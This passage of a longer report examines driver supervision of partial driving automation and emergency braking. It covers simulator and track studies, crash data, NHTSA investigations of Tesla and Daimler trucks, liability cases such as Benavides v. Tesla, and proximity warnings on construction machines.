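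Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the delay to what drivers expect to see. A driver at the controls brakes when the object ahead starts to look larger quickly, but one who expects the car to brake lets the object grow larger still before concluding that something is wrong. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study of drivers whose adaptive cruise control failed without any alert. Those drivers braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to wait for the car to brake because ordinary cruise control never slows for traffic.

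All 76 people drove with automation, so the result does not show how many would have crashed without it. An obstacle that appears with three seconds to spare is also much harder to avoid than the usual hazard. The experiment does show that watching the road is not enough to prevent a crash. A camera that checked only gaze direction would have classified these drivers as attentive.

The driver's supervision is also separate from the emergency function, which can warn or brake only for obstacles the system detects. If an alarm had sounded when the obstacle appeared, a driver travelling at 70 km/h who braked 1.5 seconds later, at 9 m/s², would have stopped in about 50 m. An automatic brake would have needed less distance. Either could have prevented the crashes, but the premise of the test was that the system could not detect the obstacle. Real systems have such gaps. NTSB (2026), the US accident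 investigator, concluded that overreliance contributed to two fatal crashes in which Ford's hands-free system did not stop for stationary vehicles.

### Why a supervising driver has to be so good

With emergency braking, the driver is expected to respond to hazards first and the system is the backup. Partial automation reverses these roles, which makes the driver's lapses in attention much more dangerous.

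Suppose a driver in full control fails to deal with one hazard in 1,000 and crashes. An automatic brake that prevents half of these crashes lowers the rate to one in 2,000. Suppose instead that partial automation handles 950 of every 1,000 hazards and leaves 50 to the supervising driver. If the driver misses one of those 50, the crash rate is still one in 1,000. The automation has not improved safety, even though the driver dealt with 98 percent of the hazards left to them.

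At the test-track failure rate of 28 percent, there would be 14 crashes instead of one. That forecast is far too pessimistic, because most real hazards are easier to handle than that obstacle and the emergency brake would respond to some of the hazards the driver missed. But better automation does not necessarily solve the problem. If it handles 990 hazards instead of 950, only ten remain for the driver, but they come at longer intervals and the driver has become more used to not acting. Victor and colleagues call this the irony of automation, after a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge.

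### Seeing a hazard by day and in the dark

Drivers who hand over the steering could in principle see the road better, because they have more time to look around. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues tested this at the University of Leeds (*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, 2026). Forty-eight people travelled through a simulated town at 30 mph (48 km/h), by day and at night. They drove themselves on some runs and on others supervised hands-off partial automation, which they knew could not respond to any hazard.

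Drivers first looked at the hazards about equally early in both modes, except that supervising drivers were half a second quicker to notice a pedestrian who walked up to the left kerb and stopped. However, supervising drivers were slower to react. The table gives the average time of the driver's first reaction, measured from when the situation became dangerous. A negative number means that the driver reacted before then.

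| Hazard | Driving manually | Supervising automation |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing from the left | −0.6 s | 0.4 s |
| Pedestrian crossing from the right | 0.0 s | 0.7 s |
| Oncoming car turning across the road | −1.6 s | −0.6 s |

The delays range from about 0.6 to 1.1 seconds, during which the car covers 9 to 14 m. When a pedestrian appears at 25 m, as in the earlier example, such a delay would use up most or all of the time the driver has to begin braking.

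Darkness instead affected detection. At night, drivers took 0.6 seconds longer than by day to first look at the pedestrian who stopped at the left kerb, and fewer reacted at all. For hazards that did develop, darkness made no measurable difference to when drivers reacted. Lee and colleagues also did not find that automation delayed reactions more at night than by day, although 48 people may be too few to reveal a small difference. These results suggest that drivers using partial automation at night can be late both to notice a hazard and to act on it.

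Part of the delay may come from the instructions to keep the automation on as much as possible, which gave participants a reason to wait until they were sure. Owners have a similar reason if braking switches the system off and they have to restart it. The participants also met an event about once a minute, which probably kept them more alert than an uneventful motorway would.

### A month with the car

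In two studies, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people cars for four weeks and filmed them driving, because half-hour experiments cannot show what happens once the novelty wears off. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes both studies.

In the Volvo study, 29 people drove a 2017 S90. They ate, groomed themselves and used their phones and other electronics more often with the car's partial automation on than when driving unassisted. The cars received two software updates during the study, so there were three groups of drivers. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, as one would expect if trust grew with experience. The third group was distracted more than 30 percent of the time from the start.

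Drivers may switch on the automation when the road is easy, or because they want to answer a message, so the comparison does not prove that automation caused all of the extra distraction. But the increase over the month in two of the groups is hard to explain by road conditions alone, and it fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account well.

In the Tesla study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Model 3 for a little over 12,000 miles (19,000 km) with Autopilot on. A sensor in the steering wheel checked for slight turning forces. If it detected none, the car showed a reminder, then gave stronger alerts, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

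The drivers received 3,858 warnings, about one every 5 km. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26 percent, while escalations fell by 64 percent. The drivers had learned how to make the reminder go away. Around the reminders, they looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often than at first, and they let go of the wheel again sooner after each reminder.

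The films show that the drivers became less attentive, although the escalations alone would suggest that they had become much more attentive. The drivers had learned to apply force to the wheel, which was what the sensor measured.

### Crash rates

More distraction does not necessarily lead to more crashes, because the car is doing some of the driving. Adaptive cruise control tends to keep longer following gaps than drivers do, and drivers change lanes less often when using it. If these benefits outweighed the distraction, cars with partial automation would crash less often than similar cars with only emergency functions.

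In the best-documented comparison, which uses insurance data described by IIHS, adding partial automation to Nissans and BMWs did not significantly reduce claims beyond what their crash avoidance systems had achieved. Adaptive cruise control by itself may have helped in the BMWs. Their claims for damage to other vehicles were 25 percent lower with it, compared with 13 percent lower with warning and automatic braking alone.

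Cicchino then examined police reports from 17 states for 2013 to 2022. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic braking had 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without any crash avoidance. The reduction was 54 percent for those that also had adaptive cruise control, and 62 percent for those with ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation. Taken at face value, the last two figures mean that partial automation prevented about a sixth of the crashes that remained with adaptive cruise control.

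But the benefit was just as large on slow roads, where people have little reason to use the system. Below 37 mph (60 km/h), its lane centring works only when there is a vehicle to follow. The differences in crash rates were also greatest in the dark, and Cicchino found that Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have better headlights. Better headlights alone reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15 percent, so some of the apparent benefit of automation may have come from the headlights.

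The lack of a clear benefit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because neither study could tell whether the automation was on at the time of a crash. If owners use it for a tenth of their driving, halving their crashes there would lower their total by only 5 percent, and increasing those crashes by half would raise the total by the same amount. Either change could be too small to distinguish from the effects of differences between cars and buyers. The cars studied are also old by now, the newest dating from 2019.

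Statements from 2026 give little reason to revise the earlier finding. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, Jessica Jermakian of IIHS reported no benefit from combining adaptive cruise control with lane centring, and said drivers do more secondary tasks while using them. IIHS's president, David Harkey, had compared partial automation with power windows and heated seats in 2024. He was a little more positive in WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026), where he thought it can make driving safer but worried that it would enable distraction. He gave no crash figures with this newer remark.

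### Reminders, lockouts and driver monitoring

On the Gothenburg track, attention reminders kept drivers' eyes and hands where the researchers wanted them, but did not prevent the crashes. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not prevent them either. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel hit the obstacle, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to. Those required to hold the wheel also did not start steering earlier.

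Holding the wheel may help more when the steering itself fails. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment in which the car drifted out of its lane without an alert. More drivers corrected the drift if the system responded to ignored reminders by requiring hands on the wheel. A driver holding the wheel can feel a wrong turn at once, but can't feel an obstacle ahead.

Reminders also work too slowly to help with a particular hazard. The European rules that Pipkorn and colleagues describe allow drivers to keep their hands off the wheel for 15 seconds before a visual warning and 30 seconds before a sound. At 70 km/h, a car covers almost 300 m in 15 seconds, and the obstacle on the test track appeared at 60 m. A reminder can at most improve the odds that the driver is ready when something happens.

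Lockouts have a mixed record. Only 72 of the 3,858 Tesla warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout, so the threat of a lockout appears to influence most drivers. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16. Losing Autopilot for the rest of the trip evidently did not deter that driver, though a longer ban might. Even the others mainly learned to respond to the reminder in time.

A camera that watches the driver's face is harder to trick than a steering-wheel sensor, which a driver can satisfy by nudging the wheel. It would also avoid many false warnings, since about half of the Tesla warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. IIHS now rates such safeguards, and its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that many cars do not adequately check whether the driver is looking at the road. There is still little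 evidence on how many crashes camera monitoring prevents. It should reduce phone use, which is a substantial benefit, but it cannot detect whether a driver who is looking at an obstacle understands that the car will not stop for it.

Slow responses to reminders may be a better sign of trouble. In the Gothenburg data, drivers who responded slowly were more likely to crash later, as were those who looked at the road too little and those who stared fixedly at the centre of it. A simple check for eyes on the road would classify this last group as attentive. A monitoring system could combine these signs and switch to more frequent alerts, or withdraw the automation, before a hazard appears.

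Telling drivers about the system's limits did not work on the test track, even when they were taught in a classroom. Muslim and Itoh had better results in their month-long simulator study, but their drivers met the hazards repeatedly and could see the system fail. This matches Parasuraman's finding that people watch a machine more carefully when its reliability varies. Carmakers can hardly make systems fail on real roads to keep owners alert, but Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers would probably steer more often and trust the system less if it kept the lane less precisely.

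Sharing the steering may be a more acceptable way to achieve this. Some partial automation systems switch off whenever the driver turns the wheel, while Ford's and Nissan's stay on and let the driver adjust the car's position in the lane. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* surveyed 1,260 regular users. Those whose cars allowed shared steering were 40 to 48 percent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Drivers may not act on the road as they say they would in a survey, and buyers of different makes may differ in caution. Still, the advantage is plausible, because a driver who can steer without restarting the system has less reason to wait to see whether the car will handle the problem.

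## Investigations, court cases and the driver's responsibility

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that underlies traffic law in most of Europe, makes the driver responsible for controlling the vehicle. Article 13.1, which Inagaki cites in discussing automatic action, requires drivers to have their vehicle under control "in all circumstances" and always be able to perform any manoeuvre required of them. It also requires them to slow down when visibility is poor and to be able to stop within the distance they can see.

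Inagaki judged that a warning is fully compatible with the convention's rule that drivers must keep control, but that automatic braking is not, because the system takes control on its own. The duty to stop within the visible distance weakens that objection. A driver travelling at 50 km/h needs 33 m to stop. If the driver can see only 25 m ahead, they have already lost the control that the convention requires, and automatic braking restores some of it.

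### What later rules changed

An amendment in force since March 2016 removed most of the conflict by adding paragraph 5bis to Article 8. Under this paragraph, a system that influences the driving counts as compatible with the driver's duty of control if it meets the UN's technical regulations for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. Soft protection is therefore compatible even where no UN regulation covers it, but hard protection, such as a locked steering wheel, needs a regulation that allows it.

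Another amendment, Article 34bis, took effect in July 2022. The convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and an automated driving system can now satisfy that requirement if it complies with technical rules and national law. The amendment covers only systems that do all the driving. Under partial automation, the person in the driver's seat is still the driver, and Article 13 still applies.

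UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers "driver control assistance systems", roughly SAE Level 2. It leaves responsibility with the driver but requires the manufacturer to ensure that the driver can realistically meet it. The car must check whether the driver is watching the road and, if the driver looks away, ask for attention within five seconds. It must also try to detect when it is reaching its limits and alert the driver. Manufacturers may not describe the system in a way that leads customers to overestimate it. Later amendments let approved systems start some manoeuvres on motorways without a request from the driver.

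A car at 100 km/h covers 139 m in five seconds, which is still a long way if something is in the road. The regulation's larger effect is that an authority examines the system before anyone can buy it. In the US, manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA usually looks for a defect only after complaints or crashes.

The US and Japan have not joined the Vienna Convention. They belong to the older 1949 Geneva Convention, which also requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles, and both countries hold the driver responsible under their own laws.

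### Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle principles

The design principles of Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, which carmakers, academics and government agencies settled between 1996 and 2000, make the driver responsible for safe driving. As Inagaki describes them, the driver has the primary role and should monitor the system while it acts. The system should follow the driver's intent, support steady driving, avoid causing overtrust, yield when the driver intervenes, and hand back control smoothly when it reaches its limits.

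That last guideline suits adaptive cruise control, which runs for an hour at a time. It makes little sense for an emergency brake, because nobody can monitor, judge and correct a machine within one second. Inagaki notes that the project's systems were generally designed on the assumption that the driver was in control, with an exception for pre-crash braking in highly time-critical situations.

The transport ministry and the police treated this exception warily. They accepted systems that lighten the driver's work, such as adaptive cruise control, and systems that amplify what the driver does, such as anti-lock brakes, but were much more cautious about any system that could back up or replace the driver. They feared inattentive drivers, so pre-crash braking was at first limited to reducing damage.

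Delaying braking by 0.4 seconds out of legal caution could lead to a collision that the car would otherwise avoid. Suppose a car travelling at 60 km/h brakes at 9 m/s². If it starts braking one second before it would hit an obstacle, it stops in time. If it waits until 0.6 seconds before, it hits the obstacle at 36 km/h. Braking late is still far better than not braking, because it removes about 65 percent of the car's kinetic energy.

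Some participants in the project saw this problem and wanted more precise research on overreliance, so that drivers, especially older ones, would not lose the benefit of a system that could step in for them. In December 2009 the project set up a task force on how to share authority and responsibility, including the legal questions. Japan later changed its policy, and since November 2021 it has required automatic emergency braking on new models of domestically produced passenger cars.

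### Tesla's driving software in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is partial automation despite its name, and Tesla tells drivers to supervise it at all times. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. Glare and fog can blind cameras as well as drivers, so Tesla added software that should detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver.

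On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 into crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. By 18 March 2026 the agency had counted nine crashes, with one death and one reported injury, and it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which is more thorough and can lead to a recall. Its findings are in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

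In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Cameras are a poor backup for a blinded driver because the same conditions can impair both. An image washed out by glare can also resemble an empty road, so software that misses the car ahead may not detect that its view is impaired.

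An alert just before impact is nearly useless. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 9 m/s² needs about 85 m to stop, so the alert has to come at least three seconds before the car would hit the obstacle. In the Leeds simulator study, drivers who were supervising the system reacted 0.6 to 1.1 seconds later than those who were driving themselves. That delay would increase the stopping distance to between 101 and 115 m.

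Yet a poor-visibility alert should be one of the easiest warnings to give in time. The system can detect that visibility is too low before any hazard appears, without having to predict a collision. The nine crashes are therefore evidence against this detector more than against warnings in general.

Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a November 2023 fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency extended the inquiry to an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, raised concerns about both the original and updated systems, and added six more recent incidents for analysis.

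NHTSA has not published how far FSD drives in fog, so the nine crashes among millions of cars cannot be turned into a crash rate and compared with that of human drivers. NHTSA also believes crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying them uniformly.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, contains 24 numbered requests to Tesla. The agency wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in. One request concerns Tesla's 2024 decision to change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. Removing the sound looks hard to justify, because the warning is meant to reach someone whose attention may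 have wandered. Tesla might have had a reason, such as frequent false alerts that annoyed drivers, and NHTSA asked for the studies behind the decision.

The agency also asked for a timeline showing how long the software takes to recognise fog after it comes into view, then to alert the driver, then to switch itself off, and whether the car brakes or slows before switching off. The question about braking matters because the car could act as well as warn. Slowing gently from 100 to 60 km/h, at 2 m/s², would take less than six seconds and cut the driver's stopping distance from 85 m to about 40 m before anyone had seen an obstacle.

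But slowing for every patch of glare would produce false activations, and NHTSA is also requiring Tesla to list the changes it has made since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking and slowing in poor visibility, along with any trade-offs it observed. Making the software less sensitive to glare may also make it slower to detect when the cameras really cannot see. No public evidence shows whether Tesla's changes had this effect.

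NHTSA also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. Its letter does not describe the document's contents.

NHTSA then quoted 15 public statements and asked whether each was accurate. In one, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, responded to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying that it "can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla said FSD could drive in whiteout conditions. A driver who believes these statements has little reason to take over when the road is no longer visible. Tesla may have encouraged this overtrust, which makes the small print about supervision a less persuasive defence.

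Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those on the individual crashes, the design of the alerts, "Radar Saves Us" and false braking. NHTSA has not announced a recall or closed the analysis.

In 2025 the agency raised a related concern about a function that would suggest FSD to drivers who seemed drowsy. Topka (2025), writing to Tesla as director of NHTSA's defects office, objected that this would recommend the system to people who might be unable to supervise it. A drowsy driver probably does drift less with automatic steering, but is also the only backup when the system fails.

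### Braking when nothing is there

NHTSA has also investigated cars that brake when they shouldn't. On 16 February 2022 it opened an inquiry, PE22002, into sudden slowing on open roads, which drivers call phantom braking, in Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) reports 354 complaints and no crashes up to that point.

The agency closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action. By then it had about 25,900 reports for 695,000 cars, after removing duplicates, and had still identified no collisions, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). In a typical report, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop. Drivers usually ended the braking by pressing the accelerator.

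The distances involved help to explain why nobody crashed. If a car loses 15 mph over two seconds, a car following at constant speed gains about 7 m on it. A driver following only 15 m behind would still have about 8 m left, and the Tesla's driver could speed up again. The braking was frightening and perhaps dangerous in dense traffic, but it was soft protection, and the driver was able to override it.

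These events happened only with adaptive cruise control or a more advanced driving mode switched on. NHTSA treated them as separate from automatic emergency braking, so they are weak evidence of how often emergency brakes activate falsely. Some of the pattern in Tesla's data matched the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022, and complaints later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may not explain the whole decline, because owners may also have stopped complaining or sold the cars. NHTSA closed the case, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said this was not a finding that no defect exists.

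The inquiry into Freightliner trucks does concern emergency braking and looks more serious. It began in May 2023 with 18 complaints about the Cascadia, a long-distance tractor unit. Some drivers reported a brief touch of the brakes, but NHTSA noted that others reported full braking that stopped the truck in its lane without warning.

The agency upgraded this case in October 2025 to an engineering analysis, EA25006, which covers about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) lists 347 reports, of which 24 involve a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality, although its table lists zero deaths. The reports are of possible false braking, so some of the crashes may have another cause. Daimler Truck, which makes both brands, told the agency that the vast majority of false activations were very short and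 slowed the truck by about 5 mph.

| | Tesla, unneeded braking | Daimler trucks, false emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 695,000 | About 250,000 |
| Reports | About 25,900 | 347 |
| Vehicles per report | 27 | 720 |
| Reports involving a crash | 0 | 24 |
| Worst typical outcome | Loss of 20 mph | Full stop in the lane |
| Status | Closed June 2026 | Open |

The truck reports are rarer but far more likely to involve a crash. Part of the difference may come from reporting, because a professional driver may not bother to complain about a small jolt. The rest comes from following distance and reaction time. If a truck brakes to a standstill and the truck behind brakes equally hard, they avoid a collision only if the gap between them is at least as long as the second driver's reaction time. With a one-second gap and a 1.5-second reaction time, the second truck will hit the first. In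 the cost rule, these cases belong at the high end of F, the extra cost of a false action.

NHTSA compared suppliers and found that three versions of Daimler's own Detroit Assurance system had similar failure rates, while trucks of the same models and years with another supplier's system, Wabco OnGuard, had significantly fewer claims. The two systems may also differ in how readily they brake for real hazards, which the claim rates do not show. Still, the gap suggests that frequent false braking is a fault in particular designs and that automatic braking in trucks can work without it.

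In April 2026 the agency asked Daimler how a driver can override the brake, including whether a driver who is already pressing the accelerator has to release the pedal fully before pressing it again (NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026)). A brake that required this would formally be soft protection, but it would be effectively hard for a driver with a second to react and a lorry close behind. Land Line reported in November 2026 that the investigation was still active. It also quoted Lewie Pugh of the truckers' association OOIDA, who argues that what works on a car may not work on a truck, since a half-full tanker and a trailer of paper towels have to stop quite differently.

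### How courts have divided the blame

An investigation can lead to a recall, but it does not decide who pays for a crash or who goes to prison. The most important civil case so far is *Benavides v. Tesla*. One evening in April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

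McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. Tesla argued that he caused the crash by doing this and by searching for the phone, and that no car of that time would have prevented it. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let Autopilot run on roads it was not designed for, monitored drivers poorly and oversold what the system could do.

On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal.

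The verdict shows that a jury can find a driver mostly at fault and still hold the manufacturer liable for a defective design. The Vienna Convention treats the driver's ability to override a system as a reason to permit it, but here the manufacturer's defence centred on the driver's override. The car responds the same way to a driver who decides to press the accelerator because of a fallen load and to one who presses it while groping on the floor, probably without having decided to.

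One jury's percentages do not bind another, and Tesla had won earlier trials. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected the claim of Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb while on Autopilot. That October a jury in Riverside, California, found no manufacturing defect in a Model 3 that had left a highway and hit a tree, killing its driver, Micah Lee. Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, who died in a 2018 crash while using Autopilot, just before the case went to trial in 2024, so no jury decided who was at fault.

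Criminal courts have mostly dealt with the driver alone. In 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot when the Tesla Model S he was driving left a freeway near Los Angeles, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation. A criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty and rarely considers a company's design choices, whereas a civil jury can divide the fault for such deaths by percentage.

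### The case for keeping the driver responsible

Police and regulators generally look first to the driver's responsibility. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a crash on 13 October 2026 in Fairfield, California, in which a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said they had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed this. The highway patrol said that driver assistance does not relieve drivers of responsibility.

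There is a good argument for holding the driver responsible. Someone on the spot has to notice what the machine has missed, and a driver who could blame the software for everything would have less reason to look. The rule is also simple, so victims know whom to sue without waiting for experts to reconstruct the software's decisions. And many of the driver's failures last for minutes, so a person who fell asleep or read messages for a whole journey had plenty of time to behave differently.

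The argument for holding the driver responsible is weakest when the system acts suddenly. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Teslas that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes with FSD on. It counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In some cases the car had stopped at the red light, then moved off. The agency stated that the driver "remains fully responsible at all times" and, in the same document, set out to learn whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond (NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025)).

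These positions are consistent because traffic law defines the driver's duty to other people, while defect law concerns whether the product gave an ordinary driver a fair chance to meet that duty. A system can therefore be defective even when every driver who crashed was legally at fault.

Responsibility also does less to keep people alert than the argument requires. The people on the Gothenburg test track knew that they had to intervene, and 28 percent of them still hit the obstacle while looking at it. They were in no legal danger, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of the law. But they could see that they were approaching an obstacle, which should hold a driver's attention at least as well as the thought of a lawsuit.

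### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the main objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb blame in a similar way. When the system fails, responsibility falls on the nearest person, who had only limited control over what happened, and this protects the reputations of the technology and its makers. Elish drew on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447. Early accounts of both stressed the operators' errors over the design of their controls.

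The closest case on the road is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she walked a bicycle across a dark road. The car was a self-driving prototype with a safety driver, not a driver-assistance system, but its designers faced the same choice about when it should brake and when it should warn. According to the accident investigators' preliminary report, the car's sensors registered her about six seconds before impact, and 1.3 seconds before impact the software determined that emergency braking was necessary. Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control to prevent erratic behaviour and relied on the operator to intervene, but it had not designed the system to alert the operator.

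The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down, and investigators later concluded that a phone had distracted her. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

One reply to Elish is that Vasquez, like McGee, was negligent. Vasquez's only job was to watch the road, and six seconds is enough to look up and brake. If every human error near a computer counts as a design failure, nobody at the controls is ever to blame. This objection is fair against loose uses of Elish's term but weak against Elish, who was describing how blame gets concentrated and did not claim that operators are blameless. Vasquez's failure and Uber's decision to have no alarm were both necessary for the crash to happen as it did, but only Vasquez's failure led to a conviction.

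Another reply is that courts can divide fault, as the Miami jury did, so the driver need not bear all of it. That works where the victims can afford years of litigation and the manufacturer's data survive, but less well in an ordinary traffic court. Some evidence also suggests that people tend to blame the human more than the machine. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave people descriptions of crashes in which a human and a machine shared control. When only one had made an error, people assigned most of the blame to that one. When both had, people blamed the machine less than the human. This bias may be smaller at trial, because jurors hear far more evidence than people who read a short vignette, but most crashes never go to trial.

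Legislators can also decide in advance who is responsible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the person in the driver's seat immunity from most driving offences while an authorised self-driving system is in control, and makes a company answerable instead. The immunity does not cover driver assistance, so a motorist using partial automation still has the full duty of a driver, often with less practice than someone who always steers manually.

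How long the driver had to react may be a more useful test of responsibility than the level of automation. It is reasonable to blame a driver who spent ten minutes on the phone, but not an attentive driver who failed to react in the half second between an alert and a crash. Blaming the attentive driver cannot make anyone safer, because fear of blame does not enable people to react that quickly. If ordinary people repeatedly fail at a task under the same conditions, only the manufacturer can change the result.

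Drivers outside the vehicle can also be blamed for a system's error. If a truck's automatic braking reacts to a shadow and another vehicle hits the truck from behind, courts in many places presume that the following driver was too close. That driver didn't buy the system and may never learn that the truck braked needlessly unless someone retrieves its data.

### How liability affects the design

The way courts divide blame also affects whether a manufacturer chooses to warn or to act. Suppose that a company has to pay the full cost of a false braking, because its software plainly caused it, but only a share s of the cost of a crash that braking would have prevented, because the driver was supposed to respond to the warning. For that company, the cost rule becomes

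p > F / (F + s(e_a − e_w)C)

With the first set of illustrative costs, where F is 20, C is 1000 and braking averts 60 percentage points more crashes than a warning, the threshold depends on s as follows:

| Manufacturer's share of a missed crash | Probability of a real hazard above which it pays to brake |
|---|---|
| All of it | 3.2% |
| One third | 9% |
| One tenth | 25% |
| None | Never |

A manufacturer that pays nothing for crashes its system fails to prevent does best financially by sounding an alarm and leaving the rest to the driver. Real manufacturers also care about safety ratings, sales and their customers' lives, which weakens this incentive. Still, the more completely the law blames the driver for ignoring a warning, the less a manufacturer gains from building automatic braking that makes the warning unnecessary. Rules that require automatic braking, such as the US standard,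 counteract this incentive, as would a liability rule that made manufacturers pay on the same terms for failing to act on a hazard and for acting when there was none.

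## Construction and mining machines that warn or stop by themselves

Excavator operators often work within a few metres of people on foot, who guide pipes into a trench, check its depth or direct trucks. A car's emergency brake can treat almost anyone in its path as a hazard, but an excavator that stopped for everyone nearby would get little done.

### How a work site differs from a road

Cameras cannot fully make up for an excavator's blind areas because rain, winter conditions and dust make the picture unreliable, says Stephane Dieu, a product manager at the excavator maker Develon. His comments appear in *The evolution of construction site safety* (2026), an article that is partly marketing because the trade publisher KHL produced it with Develon. Engine noise adds to the problem, because people on foot may not hear a machine approaching.

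Construction machines usually travel slowly, but they can swing fast. If an excavator turns at 10 revolutions a minute (60 degrees a second) with its bucket 8 m from the centre, the bucket moves at about 30 km/h. Suppose that the system needs 0.3 seconds to detect a person, that a warned operator needs another 1.5 seconds to react, and that the brakes take one second to stop a full-speed swing. After a person comes into range, the machine turns this far before it stops:

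| | Full swing speed | Half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Warned operator | 138° | 62° |
| Automatic stop | 48° | 17° |

An excavator loading a truck may swing only 90 degrees, and at full speed it would finish that swing before the operator reacted to the alarm. This timing is illustrative, but it shows why a warning can come too late even when the machine is not travelling.

Accident statistics rarely separate people on foot from other victims. *Smart Helmet-Based Proximity Warning System to Improve Occupational Safety on the Road* cites US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2017, when 27 percent of 1,083 construction and mining casualties, or about 290, were related to collisions with equipment. In US mining, being struck or caught by machinery or haulage equipment accounted for more than 40 percent of deaths and permanent disabilities between 2000 and 2007, according to *Proximity Detection*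 by NIOSH, the US government's research institute for safety at work.

### Cameras, radar and worn tags

A machine can either detect people directly or communicate with a tag they wear. The table draws mainly on a comparison in ISO 16001, *Earth-moving machinery* (2017).

| Technology | Strength | Weakness on a work site |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and screen | Works in low light | Mud, dust and direct sun spoil the picture, and the operator has to look at it |
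| Radar | Dirt, rain and snow have little effect | Does not distinguish people from other objects |
| Ultrasound | Measures distance accurately | Reaches 6 m at most |
| Laser scanner | Covers a precisely shaped zone | Sunlight, steam and smoke interfere |
| Worn radio tag | Works in every direction, up to 20 m away | Misses anyone without a tag, and the wearer's body can block the signal |

Tags suit an underground mine, where the employer knows who is present and can give everyone a tag. They also work when neither the operator nor a camera can see through the dust, so they are a good backup for human sight. On a building site, a delivery driver or a passer-by may have no tag. Cameras with software that recognises people suit these sites better, although mud on the lens can block their view.

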